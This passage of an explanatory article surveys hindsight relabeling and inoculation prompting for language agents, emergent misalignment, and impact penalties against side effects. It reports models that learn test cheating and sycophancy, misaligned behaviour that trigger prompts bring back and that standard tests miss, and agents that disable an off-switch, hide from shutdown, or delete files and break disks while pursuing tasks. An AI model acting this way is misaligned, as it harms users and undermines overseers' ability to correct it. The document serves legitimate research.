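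The language models in these experiments are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Better agents may gain less, because they produce fewer failures that can be relabeled. When *AgentHER* repeated its procedure with runs from the newly trained model, the success rate rose only from 26.5 to 27.9 and then to 28.2 percent. The share of failures that the pipeline could relabel fell from 71.5 to 66 percent.

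In *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) used relabeling with newer models, including GPT-5.2, to write notes for the agent to consult instead of changing its weights. With GPT-5.2, the whole system raised success on a test of computer use from 63.0 to 68.3 percent. The researchers report that relabeling contributed to the gains on every test they ran. They also had the agent attempt each rewritten task from scratch, and it failed about half the time, even though its earlier run had supposedly accomplished the task.

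## What does a model learn when the instruction is rewritten to fit its mistake?

When a program rewrites an instruction to fit a mistaken answer, the model learns that the answer is right for the new instruction. To learn directly that the answer was wrong for the original instruction, the model also needs to train on that pair, marked as a failure. In one test with web agents, adding these failed pairs accounted for 2.5 points of an 8.7-point gain. A related technique, inoculation prompting, adds a request for bad behaviour to the training instructions so that the model behaves badly less often when nobody asks for it. It often works, but prompts that resemble the added request can bring the behaviour back.

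### The first version for language models

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced Hindsight Instruction Relabeling in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*. They believe it was the first use of hindsight relabeling on language models. The model answers reasoning questions, and a program checks whether each final answer is correct. If an answer is wrong, the program replaces the instruction with one that a wrong answer satisfies. The model then trains to give that answer under the new instruction.

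A model trained this way might ignore the instruction and give the same answer regardless. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore added a contrastive loss:

L = −Σᵢ log [ P(oᵢ | qᵢ, pᵢ) / Σₖ P(oᵢ | qₖ, pₖ) ]

Here oᵢ is an answer, and qᵢ and pᵢ are its question and instruction. The sum over k covers all question-instruction pairs in the training batch. The loss is low when an answer is likely under its own pair and unlikely under the others.

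On 12 reasoning tasks, the small model FLAN-T5-large averaged 68 percent correct after this training. It averaged 56 percent when trained to imitate only its correct answers and 35 percent when trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers removed several parts of the method to test their effects, but they didn't remove the contrastive loss, so its contribution is unknown.

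### Deleting the constraint that the model broke

Many instructions combine a task with several constraints, such as a word limit or a required format. A model that meets four constraints out of five has still failed the instruction, but most of its answer was right. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, designed Hindsight Instruction Replay to learn from such near misses. For each instruction, it works like this:

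1. The model writes six answers.
2. A program checks constraints such as length with code, and another language model judges constraints such as style. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.
3. The program picks two failed answers to replay.
4. It deletes the constraints that each of these answers broke, then gives the answer a reward of 1 under the shortened instruction.
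5. The model trains on all eight records. Six have the original instruction, including the failures with their reward of 0, and two have shortened instructions.

In step 3, the program gives priority to answers that the model generated with low confidence and answers that met a large share of the constraints. The weight on the share of constraints starts at 2 and grows by 5 percent per training step, so training shifts from favouring variety to favouring near misses.

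For example, suppose the instruction is to describe a kettle for an online shop in under 50 words, mention the price and use no exclamation marks. Answer A has 40 words and mentions the price, but ends with "Order yours today!" Answer B mentions the price and has no exclamation marks, but runs to 65 words. If the program replays both, the model trains on these records:

| Answer | Constraints in the instruction | Reward |
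|---|---|---|
| A | Under 50 words, price, no exclamation marks | 0 |
| A | Under 50 words, price | 1 |
| B | Under 50 words, price, no exclamation marks | 0 |
| B | Price, no exclamation marks | 1 |

Rewarding each answer for the share of constraints it meets would be a simpler remedy, but A and B would both get 2/3, and that score doesn't show which constraint either answer broke.

Relabeling also gives the model something to learn from when every attempt fails, as it did for Xu and colleagues' robots. If all six answers get 0, adding two replayed copies that each get 1 raises the average reward to 0.25. Each copy is then 0.75 above the average, and each original is 0.25 below it.

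### What the comparison can teach

Zhang, Yao and colleagues argue that keeping both versions teaches the model what the deleted constraint demands. For a replayed answer y, part of the training objective has the form

α P(y | q′) − β P(y | q)

where q is the original instruction, q′ is the shortened one, and α and β are positive weights. Training raises this quantity by making the answer more likely under q′ and less likely under q. For answer A, the two instructions differ only in the words about exclamation marks. The model can satisfy both halves of the objective only if its behaviour depends on those words.

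A single pair could teach the model something narrower, such as avoiding that answer when the instruction is long. Many pairs with different products and the same constraint would make the general rule easier to learn. Answer B also helps because it is rewarded under an instruction that still forbids exclamation marks, so the model trains on an answer that obeys the constraint as well as one that breaks it.

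One weakness is that the penalty applies to the whole answer. Under the original instruction, it makes the model less likely to repeat A's suitable length and mention of the price, as well as its exclamation mark. The reward under the shortened instruction has the opposite effect, so the method depends on the model carrying over the good parts from the shortened instruction to the original.

The formula also gives a reward of 1 to an answer that broke every constraint, because the shortened instruction has none left to check. The selection rule makes the program less likely to replay such answers, especially later in training.

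The next table shows how often three small models met every constraint on IFBench, a test of constraint types meant to be new to the model. Scores are in percent.

| Training | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) | Qwen3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.8 | 26.2 | 29.9 |
| Reward only for meeting every constraint | 25.3 | 31.1 | 34.1 |
| Reward for the share of constraints met | 26.6 | 31.6 | 36.9 |
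| Replay of randomly chosen failures | 28.2 | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Replay of selected failures | 30.4 | 35.8 | 40.5 |

Roughly half of the improvement over the share-of-constraints reward remained when the program picked failures at random, so replay helps even without the selection rule. Across seven tests of instruction following, the full method outscored all the other training methods in 20 of 21 comparisons. The models' scores on three tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge rose or fell by less than 3 points.

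The same language model judged style in both training and testing, so some of the gains on tests other than IFBench may come from learning what that judge scores highly. IFBench doesn't have this problem because code checks its constraints.

These results show that replay helps, but they don't isolate the comparison between the two instructions. Zhang, Yao and colleagues varied how the program selects failures and how heavily it weights the share of constraints met, but they didn't try removing the failed originals. They also show two examples in which the trained model attends more to the words that state constraints, such as "capital letters", which fits their explanation.

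### Preferring the same run under another goal

*AgentHER*, whose pipeline rewrites the goals of failed web and tool-use runs, comes closer to testing the comparison. Broken constraints accounted for 30.7 percent of its failed runs on WebArena and 17.6 percent on ToolBench. These failures were also among the most useful to relabel. The next table shows how many points relabeling added for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, by type of failure.

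| Type of failure | WebArena | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished task | +11.0 | +12.7 |
| Broken constraint | +9.6 | +11.0 |
| Tool error | +2.0 | +1.8 |

A run that breaks one constraint often contains a lot of correct work, whereas a crashed tool leaves little to relabel.

Preference training normally compares two answers to one request. *AgentHER* instead compares one run under two requests, and the model learns to prefer the run under the new goal to the same run under the old one. The loss for run τ, with new goal ĝ and original goal g, is

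L = −w log σ( β [ r(τ, ĝ) − r(τ, g) ] )

The term r(τ, g) is how much training has raised the run's log probability under goal g. The function σ turns the gap between the two terms into a number from 0 to 1, β is set to 0.1, and w is smaller for runs with worse errors. The loss depends on the two terms only through their gap, so the model can lower it just by making the run less likely under the original goal. Imitating the relabeled run makes it more likely under the new goal, which this loss alone does not guarantee.

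Relabeling raised the model's success rate on WebArena by 8.7 points with the preference pairs and by 6.2 points without them. Some of the 2.5-point difference may come from the additional training stage, which the model without the pairs skipped.

In one example from ToolBench, a user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that was open late on Sundays and had a vegan menu. The pipeline recorded that the city had no such starred restaurant. It then rewrote the request to ask for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu, and the explanation for accepting it describes the missing constraints as "satisfied vacuously". The new pair is a reasonable example of how to recommend a restaurant. But it doesn't show the right response to the original request, which was to tell the user that no such restaurant existed.

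In another example, deleting a constraint hid an error. A user asked for open issues on a software project that had gone 30 days without an update. The agent found 11 open issues, saw that 8 had recent updates, and reported "8 open issues, all recent, no stale issues found". By those numbers, the other three were stale, so the answer was wrong. The pipeline instead treated the request as having no matches and changed it to ask for all open issues. Both judging models accepted the change because the agent had retrieved all 11, although its final report still mentioned only 8. A model that imitates this run learns to answer a request for the full list with an incomplete one.

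### If the original instruction disappears

Suppose a model writes 100 descriptions of kettles, each from an instruction to stay within a word limit, mention the price and avoid exclamation marks. All of them meet the first two constraints, but 95 contain exclamation marks. If the program deletes broken constraints and discards the original instructions, only five of the remaining instructions ban exclamation marks.

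The five remaining examples all obey the ban, and whether an answer contains an exclamation mark doesn't depend on luck. With enough data, a model that imitates these examples would therefore learn to obey the ban whenever it appears.

The model would have only five examples with the ban and 95 very similar ones without it. It could fit most of them by always using exclamation marks and ignoring the last constraint. If all 100 answers had broken the ban, the constraint would disappear from the training data, and the model would learn nothing about it. Deletion therefore most often removes the constraints that the model breaks most often.

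Keeping the originals adds 95 records in which the instruction includes the ban and the answer breaks it. Failures alone don't show the model what to write instead, but they do show that the constraint was broken. The earlier objection that relabeled imitation silently treats failures as successes at something else is strongest for constraints the model almost never meets.

### Asking for the mistake in advance

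After deletion, the instruction doesn't mention the mistake. Trainers can also make the instruction request the mistake, as in inoculation prompting, which two teams published in October 2025. They train a model on examples of bad behaviour with an instruction that requests the behaviour, then remove the request when people use the model.

Inoculation prompting is related to hindsight relabeling but isn't a form of it. Trainers usually choose one request in advance and add it to every example, instead of deriving a new goal from each run. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) list Hindsight Experience Replay among related methods. They note that such methods need labels to separate good outputs from bad ones, whereas theirs needs only a description of the bad behaviour.

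In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example also included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

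Another of their experiments is closer to relabeling, because the instruction depended on what each example contained. Half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish ones carried the instruction to speak Spanish. The resulting model reliably answered in French.

Wichers and colleagues tested the idea on four sets of training data that taught a useful skill along with a bad habit:

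| Training data | Bad habit | Result with suitable requests |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the test shown | Cheating on tests | Less cheating, more correct code |
| Restaurant reviews where a mention of ambiance always meant a high score | Scoring by topic | Most of the lost accuracy recovered |
| Math problems where the user was always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Less agreement, usually with slightly lower accuracy |
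| Persuasive but rude replies from Reddit | Harassment | Lower harassment scores, slightly more persuasive replies |

In the coding test, the model trained only on solutions that cheated. With two of the four training instructions that asked for cheating, it still wrote more correct solutions after training than before. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on a particular programming language, worked much worse, so the benefit didn't come just from changing the prompt between training and testing.

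### Why the request helps

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising to the model, which leaves training with less to change. For example, suppose a model answers in Spanish 1 percent of the time by default and 99 percent of the time when told to. Training uses the negative logarithm of this probability as its loss, so the loss for a Spanish answer is about 4.6 without the instruction and 0.01 with it. With the instruction, the model already does nearly what the example shows, so training doesn't have to change its general habits as it would without it.

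If this is right, requests that produce more of the bad behaviour before training should protect better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. The approach failed in a fifth case, where the untrained model didn't follow any of the requests to cheat.

Tan and colleagues also tested the explanation by creating an association. They first trained a model to write in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice". "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, although it doesn't mention the language. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

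Small changes of wording can have large effects. In the math test, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced its later agreement with wrong answers, but "respond as if" worked much less well. Safety training can also interfere. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that requests for harmful advice often failed to produce it, possibly because the untrained model refused. The best of ten rewordings told the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

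### When the behaviour comes back

Developers are interested in inoculation prompting because of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. For instance, models that learn to write insecure code may also start to give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this spread by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, but the models still wrote insecure code when nobody asked for it.

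Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in the reinforcement learning of its production models. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2025) found that the technique substantially reduced emergent misalignment in that training. One version of the prompt allows the model to cheat on its coding tasks, which makes cheating compatible with being a well-behaved assistant.

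But Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models can behave well on standard tests but badly under particular prompts. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. When they then gave it harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", it gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The original model and one trained on secure code didn't do this under the same prompts.

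In another experiment, researchers trained models on 90 innocent-looking personal facts that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 facts all used a distinctive answer format. When a test question asked for that format, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31 percent of the time. The researchers inoculated ten other models by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. Seven of them gave that name at most 1 percent of the time when the instruction was absent.

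Putting the instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100 percent. Some prompts that only resembled it also raised the rate. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", it ranged from 0 to 90 percent, depending on the training run. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the name back. A different inoculation prompt worked much better, with the name returning only under very similar prompts, so these rates may not hold for inoculation in general.

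Hindsight relabeling normally trains a model on its own outputs, which may make this problem less severe. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 trained on answers it had written itself, the inoculation prompt later triggered misaligned answers about 12 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent when another model had written them. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, harmless and opposite prompts triggered no misaligned answers. Using self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. The comparison with relabeling is imperfect because these models wrote their answers under the same prompt they later trained on, whereas a relabeled run comes from a model that was following a different instruction.

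The wording of a prompt may matter less than the internal state it produces. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activity under test prompts with its activity under the training prompt. The more similar the activity, the more strongly the test prompt brought back the behaviour. This similarity was a better predictor than similarity of wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

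In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the English request with an invented word. They train a new token to stand for the request, then remove it before people use the model, so users can't type it. This worked better than other inoculation methods and reduced cheating on tests, but it failed for sycophancy and harassment. Their analysis suggests that the model keeps the harmful behaviour but ordinary inputs no longer trigger it.

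An invented word doesn't always cleanly limit when the misaligned behaviour appears, either. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a model trained with such a token in several sentences. The model's misalignment score was 0.21 by default and 0.51 when the prompt mentioned a quarantine. Negating the training prompt often triggered the behaviour too.

Two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested became more willing to carry out requests for the bad behaviour after inoculation than after training without it. Trainers also need to know in advance what bad behaviour to describe, and early tests suggested that inoculation may protect less well as training gets longer.

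### Showing the good behaviour as well

Adding the request to every example has a drawback similar to that of discarding the original instruction, because the model never sees the right behaviour in the situation where people will want it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) address this in *Don't Inoculate Everything* with a small set of clean examples, which show the desired behaviour without the bad one. In their standard version, 5 percent of the original examples are clean. They repeat the clean examples until these fill a quarter of the training data, and pair them with varied ordinary prompts, including direct negations of the bad request. The other examples keep the request.

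The experiments tested this method on six combinations of model and behaviour. One task was to learn French without learning to write in capitals. In all six combinations, models trained this way showed the bad behaviour less often than models trained with standard inoculation when the prompt didn't request it. On average, they also kept more of the desired behaviour.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested whether the varied prompts mattered or only the extra clean examples did. They trained other models on the same examples, repeated equally often, but put the bad request on all of them. These models did better than those trained with standard inoculation but worse than those trained with the varied prompts. This is direct evidence that matching instructions to behaviour affects what a model learns, even when its training answers stay the same.

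The result also suggests reversing broken constraints as an alternative to deleting them. When the kettle description contains a forbidden exclamation mark, Hindsight Instruction Replay shortens the instruction to the word limit and the price, so nothing in it accounts for the exclamation mark. If Tan and colleagues' explanation is right, the model may therefore learn to use exclamation marks by default. A program could instead change the ban into a request for an exclamation mark, so that the instruction accounts for it. For the household robot, "go to the kitchen and keep the vase intact" would become "go to the kitchen and break the vase" instead of just "go to the kitchen".

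An agent trained on orders to break the vase might also break it when told to keep it intact, because the two orders closely resemble each other. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, opposite instructions sometimes triggered the bad behaviour. The training data would therefore also need successful trips under the order to keep the vase intact, like the clean examples that Dymkiewicz and colleagues pair with negations.

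The labeling program would also have to detect the breakages. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately mixed examples of the bad behaviour in with the clean ones, the behaviour appeared much more often under ordinary prompts. Adding the bad request to clean examples changed this rate comparatively little. A program that misses a broken vase would probably do more harm than one that reports a breakage that never happened.

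## Does relabeling make side effects worse?

Relabeling adds little to the damage that a narrow goal already makes likely. But it can undo attempts to prevent damage, because a penalty recorded under the original goal may disappear when the program rescores the run against a new goal. Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing side effects with and without relabeling, so both conclusions are inferences from how the algorithms work.

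### The robot would break the vase anyway

If the goal is only "in the kitchen", the short route is worth 0.774 and the long one 0.663, so a robot that learns these values always takes the short route and breaks the vase on half its trips. It would learn the same values without relabeling, from trips that all had the command "go to the kitchen". The vase isn't part of the goal, so breaking it doesn't lower the short route's value in either case.

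Relabeling does change how some damaging runs enter the data. Suppose a robot heading for the laundry ends up in the kitchen by the short route and breaks the vase. Relabeling records this failed trip as a success at reaching the kitchen, without marking the damage. A robot that learns values would have learned the same thing without this example.

Relabeling affects an imitator more, because an imitator copies each route as often as it appears in its data. Suppose the short route to the kitchen breaks the vase half the time and the long route never does. A robot obeyed 50 commands to go to the kitchen, using each route 25 times, and also ended up there by the short route on 50 trips meant for other rooms. If it imitates only the commanded trips, it breaks the vase 25 percent of the time. Adding the relabeled trips raises this to 37.5 percent. If the 50 stray trips had used the long route,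 relabeling would have lowered the rate to 12.5 percent. The effect therefore depends on which routes the robot took while pursuing other goals.

Agents that learn from written notes can also draw the wrong lesson. In the system that Kirtania and colleagues built, the notes on a failed run record what went wrong. If relabeling turns the same run into a success at another task, the notes describe the behaviour as worth repeating. Relabeling raised the share of successful runs in their data from half to about two thirds. A run that broke something could therefore become an example to follow, although Kirtania and colleagues didn't test for this.

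Relabeling can also increase damage by making agents more capable. A robot that learns to reach the kitchen has more chances to break vases on the way in than one that never gets there. Any effective training method has this effect, so a fair comparison would use the number of broken vases per successful trip.

### Three ways to label the same trip

The kind of label determines how much damage can go unrecorded in a relabeled run. Andrychowicz and colleagues define a goal g as a yes-or-no test of the state, f_g(s). A partial goal tests only some features, such as the robot's location. A full-state goal tests every feature, so f_g(s) = 1 only if s = g. When the label is a sentence, a labeler decides what to mention. The table applies all three kinds of label to a trip on which the robot reached the kitchen, broke the vase and left a light on in the hall.

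| Kind of label | Label for this trip | What a command of this kind leaves open | What the user has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial goal | In the kitchen | Everything except the location | Accept whatever else happens |
| Full final state | In the kitchen, vase broken, hall light on, and so on for every object | Nothing about the final state | Describe the whole house |
| Sentence | Go to the kitchen and break the vase | Whatever labelers tend to leave out | Know what labelers usually mention |

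With a partial goal, the user can't ask the agent to protect the vase unless the designer included the vase in the goal map before training. Partial goals keep commands short, but they permit any damage that the goal map doesn't cover.

A full-state label includes the broken vase in the goal, so the robot also learns how to break vases on request. This knowledge is useful, and it does no harm if nobody gives that command. But any command is hard to give, because it must specify the state of every object. If a house contains 20 objects that can each be intact or broken, there are about a million combinations for every place the robot could stand. Full-state labels also include every chance outcome of a run, which makes a value learner overestimate how reliably lucky actions work.

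A user could avoid describing the whole house by copying its present state and changing only the robot's location. But the goal would then require everything else to stay exactly as it is, including things other people are about to change, so the robot would have a reason to stop someone in the house from eating lunch.

When goals are written as sentences, the user can mention the vase only when it matters, but a label can be true and still incomplete. Some labeling instructions may encourage omissions. *AgentHER* tells its labeler to write a natural request that a real user might make. Hardly anyone would ask a robot to go to the kitchen and break a vase, so a labeler following this instruction may leave out the breakage.

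If labelers always mentioned breakages, "go to the kitchen" would describe only trips on which nothing broke. The robot could then learn to be careful without a special command, provided it controlled whether the vase broke. On the short route, whether the vase breaks is a matter of luck, so the robot would still learn to take that route from the 40 lucky trips. If labelers mention breakages only sometimes, the user can't tell whether "go to the kitchen" allows them.

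### Penalizing changes to the world

Users and designers can't list everything worth protecting, so several researchers looked for a general penalty on disruption. The main proposals date from 2018 to 2020. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, begin with two examples. An agent crossing a room can avoid a vase by taking a slightly longer path, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible actions would prevent the omelette, so they subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

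r(s, a) − β d(s′; b)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the state after the action and b is a baseline state. The function d measures how different s′ is from b, or how much worse, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty should be larger than the small gain from walking through the vase but smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. In one of their small simulated worlds, a sushi dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents with either of the two more refined penalties described below took the dish off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it. Copying the present state of a house into a full-state goal would create a similar incentive.

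Another baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This avoids the sushi problem but creates a new one. In a second test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, where it would otherwise break. The vase is broken in the baseline, so keeping it intact counts as a deviation. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step only. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) calls this the stepwise inaction baseline. It penalizes each change once, so the agent gains nothing by reversing a rescue. To account for delayed effects, the program must also predict what would happen next if the agent stopped acting.

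Krakovna and colleagues then measure deviation by relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s′; b) = (1/N) Σₓ max( R(b; x) − R(s′; x), 0 )

N is the number of possible states, and R(b; x) is how easily the agent can reach state x from the baseline. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can certainly reach x eventually and 0 if it never can. Suppose the robot can stand in 10 places and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes 20 states. While the vase is intact, the robot can reach all 20. After the vase breaks, the robot can reach only the 10 with a broken vase, so the deviation is 10/20, or 0.5. The long route has a deviation of 0 because every state stays reachable.

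The measure also grows with the amount of damage. With two vases there are 40 states. Breaking one vase makes 20 of them unreachable, a deviation of 0.5, and breaking both makes 30 unreachable, a deviation of 0.75. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking the other.

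Turner and colleagues propose a broader measure, attainable utility preservation. Instead of asking which states the agent can still reach, it asks how well the agent could still pursue a set of other goals, called auxiliary rewards. The agent learns a value Qᵢ for each auxiliary reward and receives

R(s, a) − λ × [ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) ]

The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose three auxiliary rewards are worth 4, 3 and 3 if the robot stands still, and 4, 3 and 1 if it breaks the vase. The values change by 2 out of a total of 10, so the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.2λ. Relative reachability is a special case with one auxiliary reward for each state and a penalty only for losses.

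Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains as well as losses in an agent's ability to pursue auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that is about to be shut down. If the robot hides, it keeps its ability to pursue every auxiliary goal. That is a gain compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

The auxiliary rewards were random, and the designers didn't have to say what counted as a side effect. Five such rewards were enough to produce careful behaviour in simple grid worlds. This worked because many goals depend on the same things, so an action that ruins one goal often ruins others. Setting the weight, λ, is harder. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing ended the run and any chance of earning auxiliary rewards. In one test, an agent that learned without a model of its surroundings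 disabled its off-switch because the comparison covered only the next step and missed most of the effect.

Neither method can be applied directly to a real house. Krakovna and colleagues compute reachability between all pairs of states, which for 20 breakable objects would mean about a trillion pairs, even if the robot never moved. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. They point out that a car on a winding road will crash if the driver stops steering, so compared with that baseline, spilling coffee in the car would count as no extra damage.

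Later work has adapted these penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline but penalizes only negative changes. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) apply Turner and colleagues' penalty to language-model agents. They replace the learned values with scores from other models or programs and adjust the penalty's weight after each undesirable outcome.

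### How relabeling can erase a penalty

A penalty for side effects survives relabeling only if the program recomputes or copies it separately from the reward for the goal. For example, the reward for an achieved goal g′ could be

R(s, a, g′) = f_g′(s′) − β d(s′; b)

Only the first term depends on the goal, so the penalty is the same under every label. Hindsight Experience Replay could include this penalty when it recomputes the reward, but its usual yes-or-no reward has no term for damage.

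Common software makes it easy to lose the penalty. Farama's *Multi-goal API* describes a standard interface for simulated robot tasks, in which the reward function receives the achieved goal, the desired goal and a dictionary called "info". A designer who wants to keep a penalty can use "info" to store the facts it requires that don't depend on the goal, such as whether a vase broke.

However, according to *Source code for stable_baselines3.her.her_replay_buffer*, the popular training library Stable-Baselines3 doesn't copy the dictionary by default, because copying can slow training down. Whenever it relabels a step, it passes an empty dictionary to the reward function. By default, 80 percent of each training sample consists of relabeled steps. Depending on how the designer wrote the reward function, the missing entry either causes an error or counts as no damage. Only the second case is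 dangerous, because nothing shows that the penalty is gone. In another library, Tianshou, the reward function for relabeled steps takes only the two goals, so it can't use any other information about damage.

Omitting the penalty from relabeled records can reverse the robot's choice. Suppose the vase stands at the kitchen door, and the robot earns 1 for arriving but loses 0.5 if it has broken the vase. The 0.5 is the relative reachability penalty from the 20-state example with β = 1. The short route is worth 0.774 × 0.75, or 0.580, so the robot correctly prefers the long route, worth 0.663. If the program adds one relabeled record without the penalty for each commanded record that has it, the average penalty falls by half. The short route then appears to be worth 0.677, and the robot takes it.

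With r relabeled records for each commanded one, the average penalty shrinks to 1/(r + 1) of its intended size. When r is 4, the designer would need a penalty five times as large to get the same effect. More training doesn't fix this, just as it doesn't fix the error about luck.

Ending a run as soon as the vase breaks denies the robot its reward for reaching the kitchen, but relabeling turns the aborted run into a success at reaching the kitchen door. The only relabeled records in which the short route leads to the kitchen then come from trips on which the vase happened to survive. The robot makes the same mistake about luck that a value learner makes with the goal "vase intact", and with enough relabeled records it again prefers the short route.

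Language-model agents can lose a penalty in a similar way. *AgentHER* relabels runs that broke a constraint but discards those with "catastrophic tool misuse". Suppose a user tells an agent to tidy a folder without deleting anything, and the agent deletes an old draft. If the first stage classifies this as a broken constraint, *AgentHER* can relabel the run as a successful example of "tidy the folder". If it classifies the deletion as catastrophic, *AgentHER* discards the run, so the agent doesn't learn to imitate it but doesn't learn to avoid deletions either.

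### Keeping the damage in the record

The simplest protection is to store information about damage where relabeling can't change it. *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy* (2024) trains a separate network to predict violations of safety constraints. One policy tries to reach the goal, and another takes over to reduce predicted violations when the first would break a constraint. The paper states that relabeling reduces the amount of constraint-breaking experience in the training data, but this claim doesn't cover how often the trained agent does damage.

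Li and Zitnik (2025), in *Hindsight Relabeling is All You Need for Reach-Avoid Learning*, relabel what the agent avoided as well as what it reached. Their agent receives a goal and a list of regions to stay out of. The training program makes two copies of each recorded run. In one, it chooses forbidden regions that the run happened to miss and marks the run as a success at avoiding them. In the other, it chooses regions that the run entered and marks it as a failure. Both copies contain the same states and actions, so the mark can reflect only whether the run entered the chosen regions. When people use the agent, they always ask for a run marked as a success.

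If the household robot broke the vase on a trip, that trip would become an example of failing to avoid the vase and of successfully avoiding something else, such as an umbrella stand. Li and Zitnik trained their agent entirely on random movements and tested it on simulated robot and maze tasks, among others. In one test with forbidden regions arranged in ways it hadn't trained on, its cost score was 35.7 percent lower than that of the best competing method, even though they had retrained that method for the new arrangement.

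Their method shows that relabeling can help an agent avoid damage if the labels record the damage. But the user still has to name the regions. The agent also imitates runs marked as successes, so runs that succeeded by luck can still mislead it.

Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relabeling on side effects either, because the competing methods differ from theirs in several ways. Schramm and colleagues compared relabeling methods on risky routes, but the harm in their tests was mostly failure to reach the goal. A direct experiment would train two agents on the same recorded runs, one with relabeling and one without, until both reached the goal equally often. It would then count damage to objects not specified in the goal. Repeating the comparison with a penalty for damage would show how much of the penalty each training method preserves.

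### How often current agents do damage

Measurements of language-model agents show that unrequested damage is a practical problem, but not whether relabeling contributes to it. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models as agents that operate a desktop computer. They use "blind goal-directedness" to mean pursuing a task regardless of whether it is safe, possible or sensible.

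In one of the 90 tasks, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies the current folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often picked one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files. In another task, the user asks for a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition, far more than the disk can hold. When the normal menus didn't work, some agents tried low-level disk commands and occasionally left the machine unable to start.

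A language model judged whether each agent intended an undesirable action and whether it carried the action out. The table shows the percentage of tasks for four of the models and the average for all nine.

| Model | Intended the action | Carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5 | 85.5 | 45.5 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 88.8 | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3 | 38.9 |
| Average of nine models | 80.8 | 41.3 |

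The small Llama model did the least damage of the four mainly because it often failed to carry out what it attempted, so a test of relabeling would have to compare agents with similar success rates. Telling the models to consider safety and context, or to reflect before acting, reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks until they reliably provoked the behaviour. Not every case is a side effect. In one, the user asks the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them, so the harm comes from doing what the user requested. The models are also more than a year old.

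Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, measure damage without a judge. They built a simulated office in which every tool declares one of four effects: computing something, reading data, changing data in a way the user can later correct, or doing something irreversible. Sending an email counts as irreversible because the recipients have read it. A program replays each run and checks whether the user approved every irreversible action. Before training, their base model deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times on the main set of test tasks.

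They also cite ClawsBench, a test with simulated email, calendar and document services, in which agents took unsafe actions in 7 to 33 percent of runs. Another study they cite, Li (2026), found that when leading agents weren't sure whether an action such as creating or sending something had worked, or when they received the same request twice, they repeated the action in 56 to 74 percent of cases.

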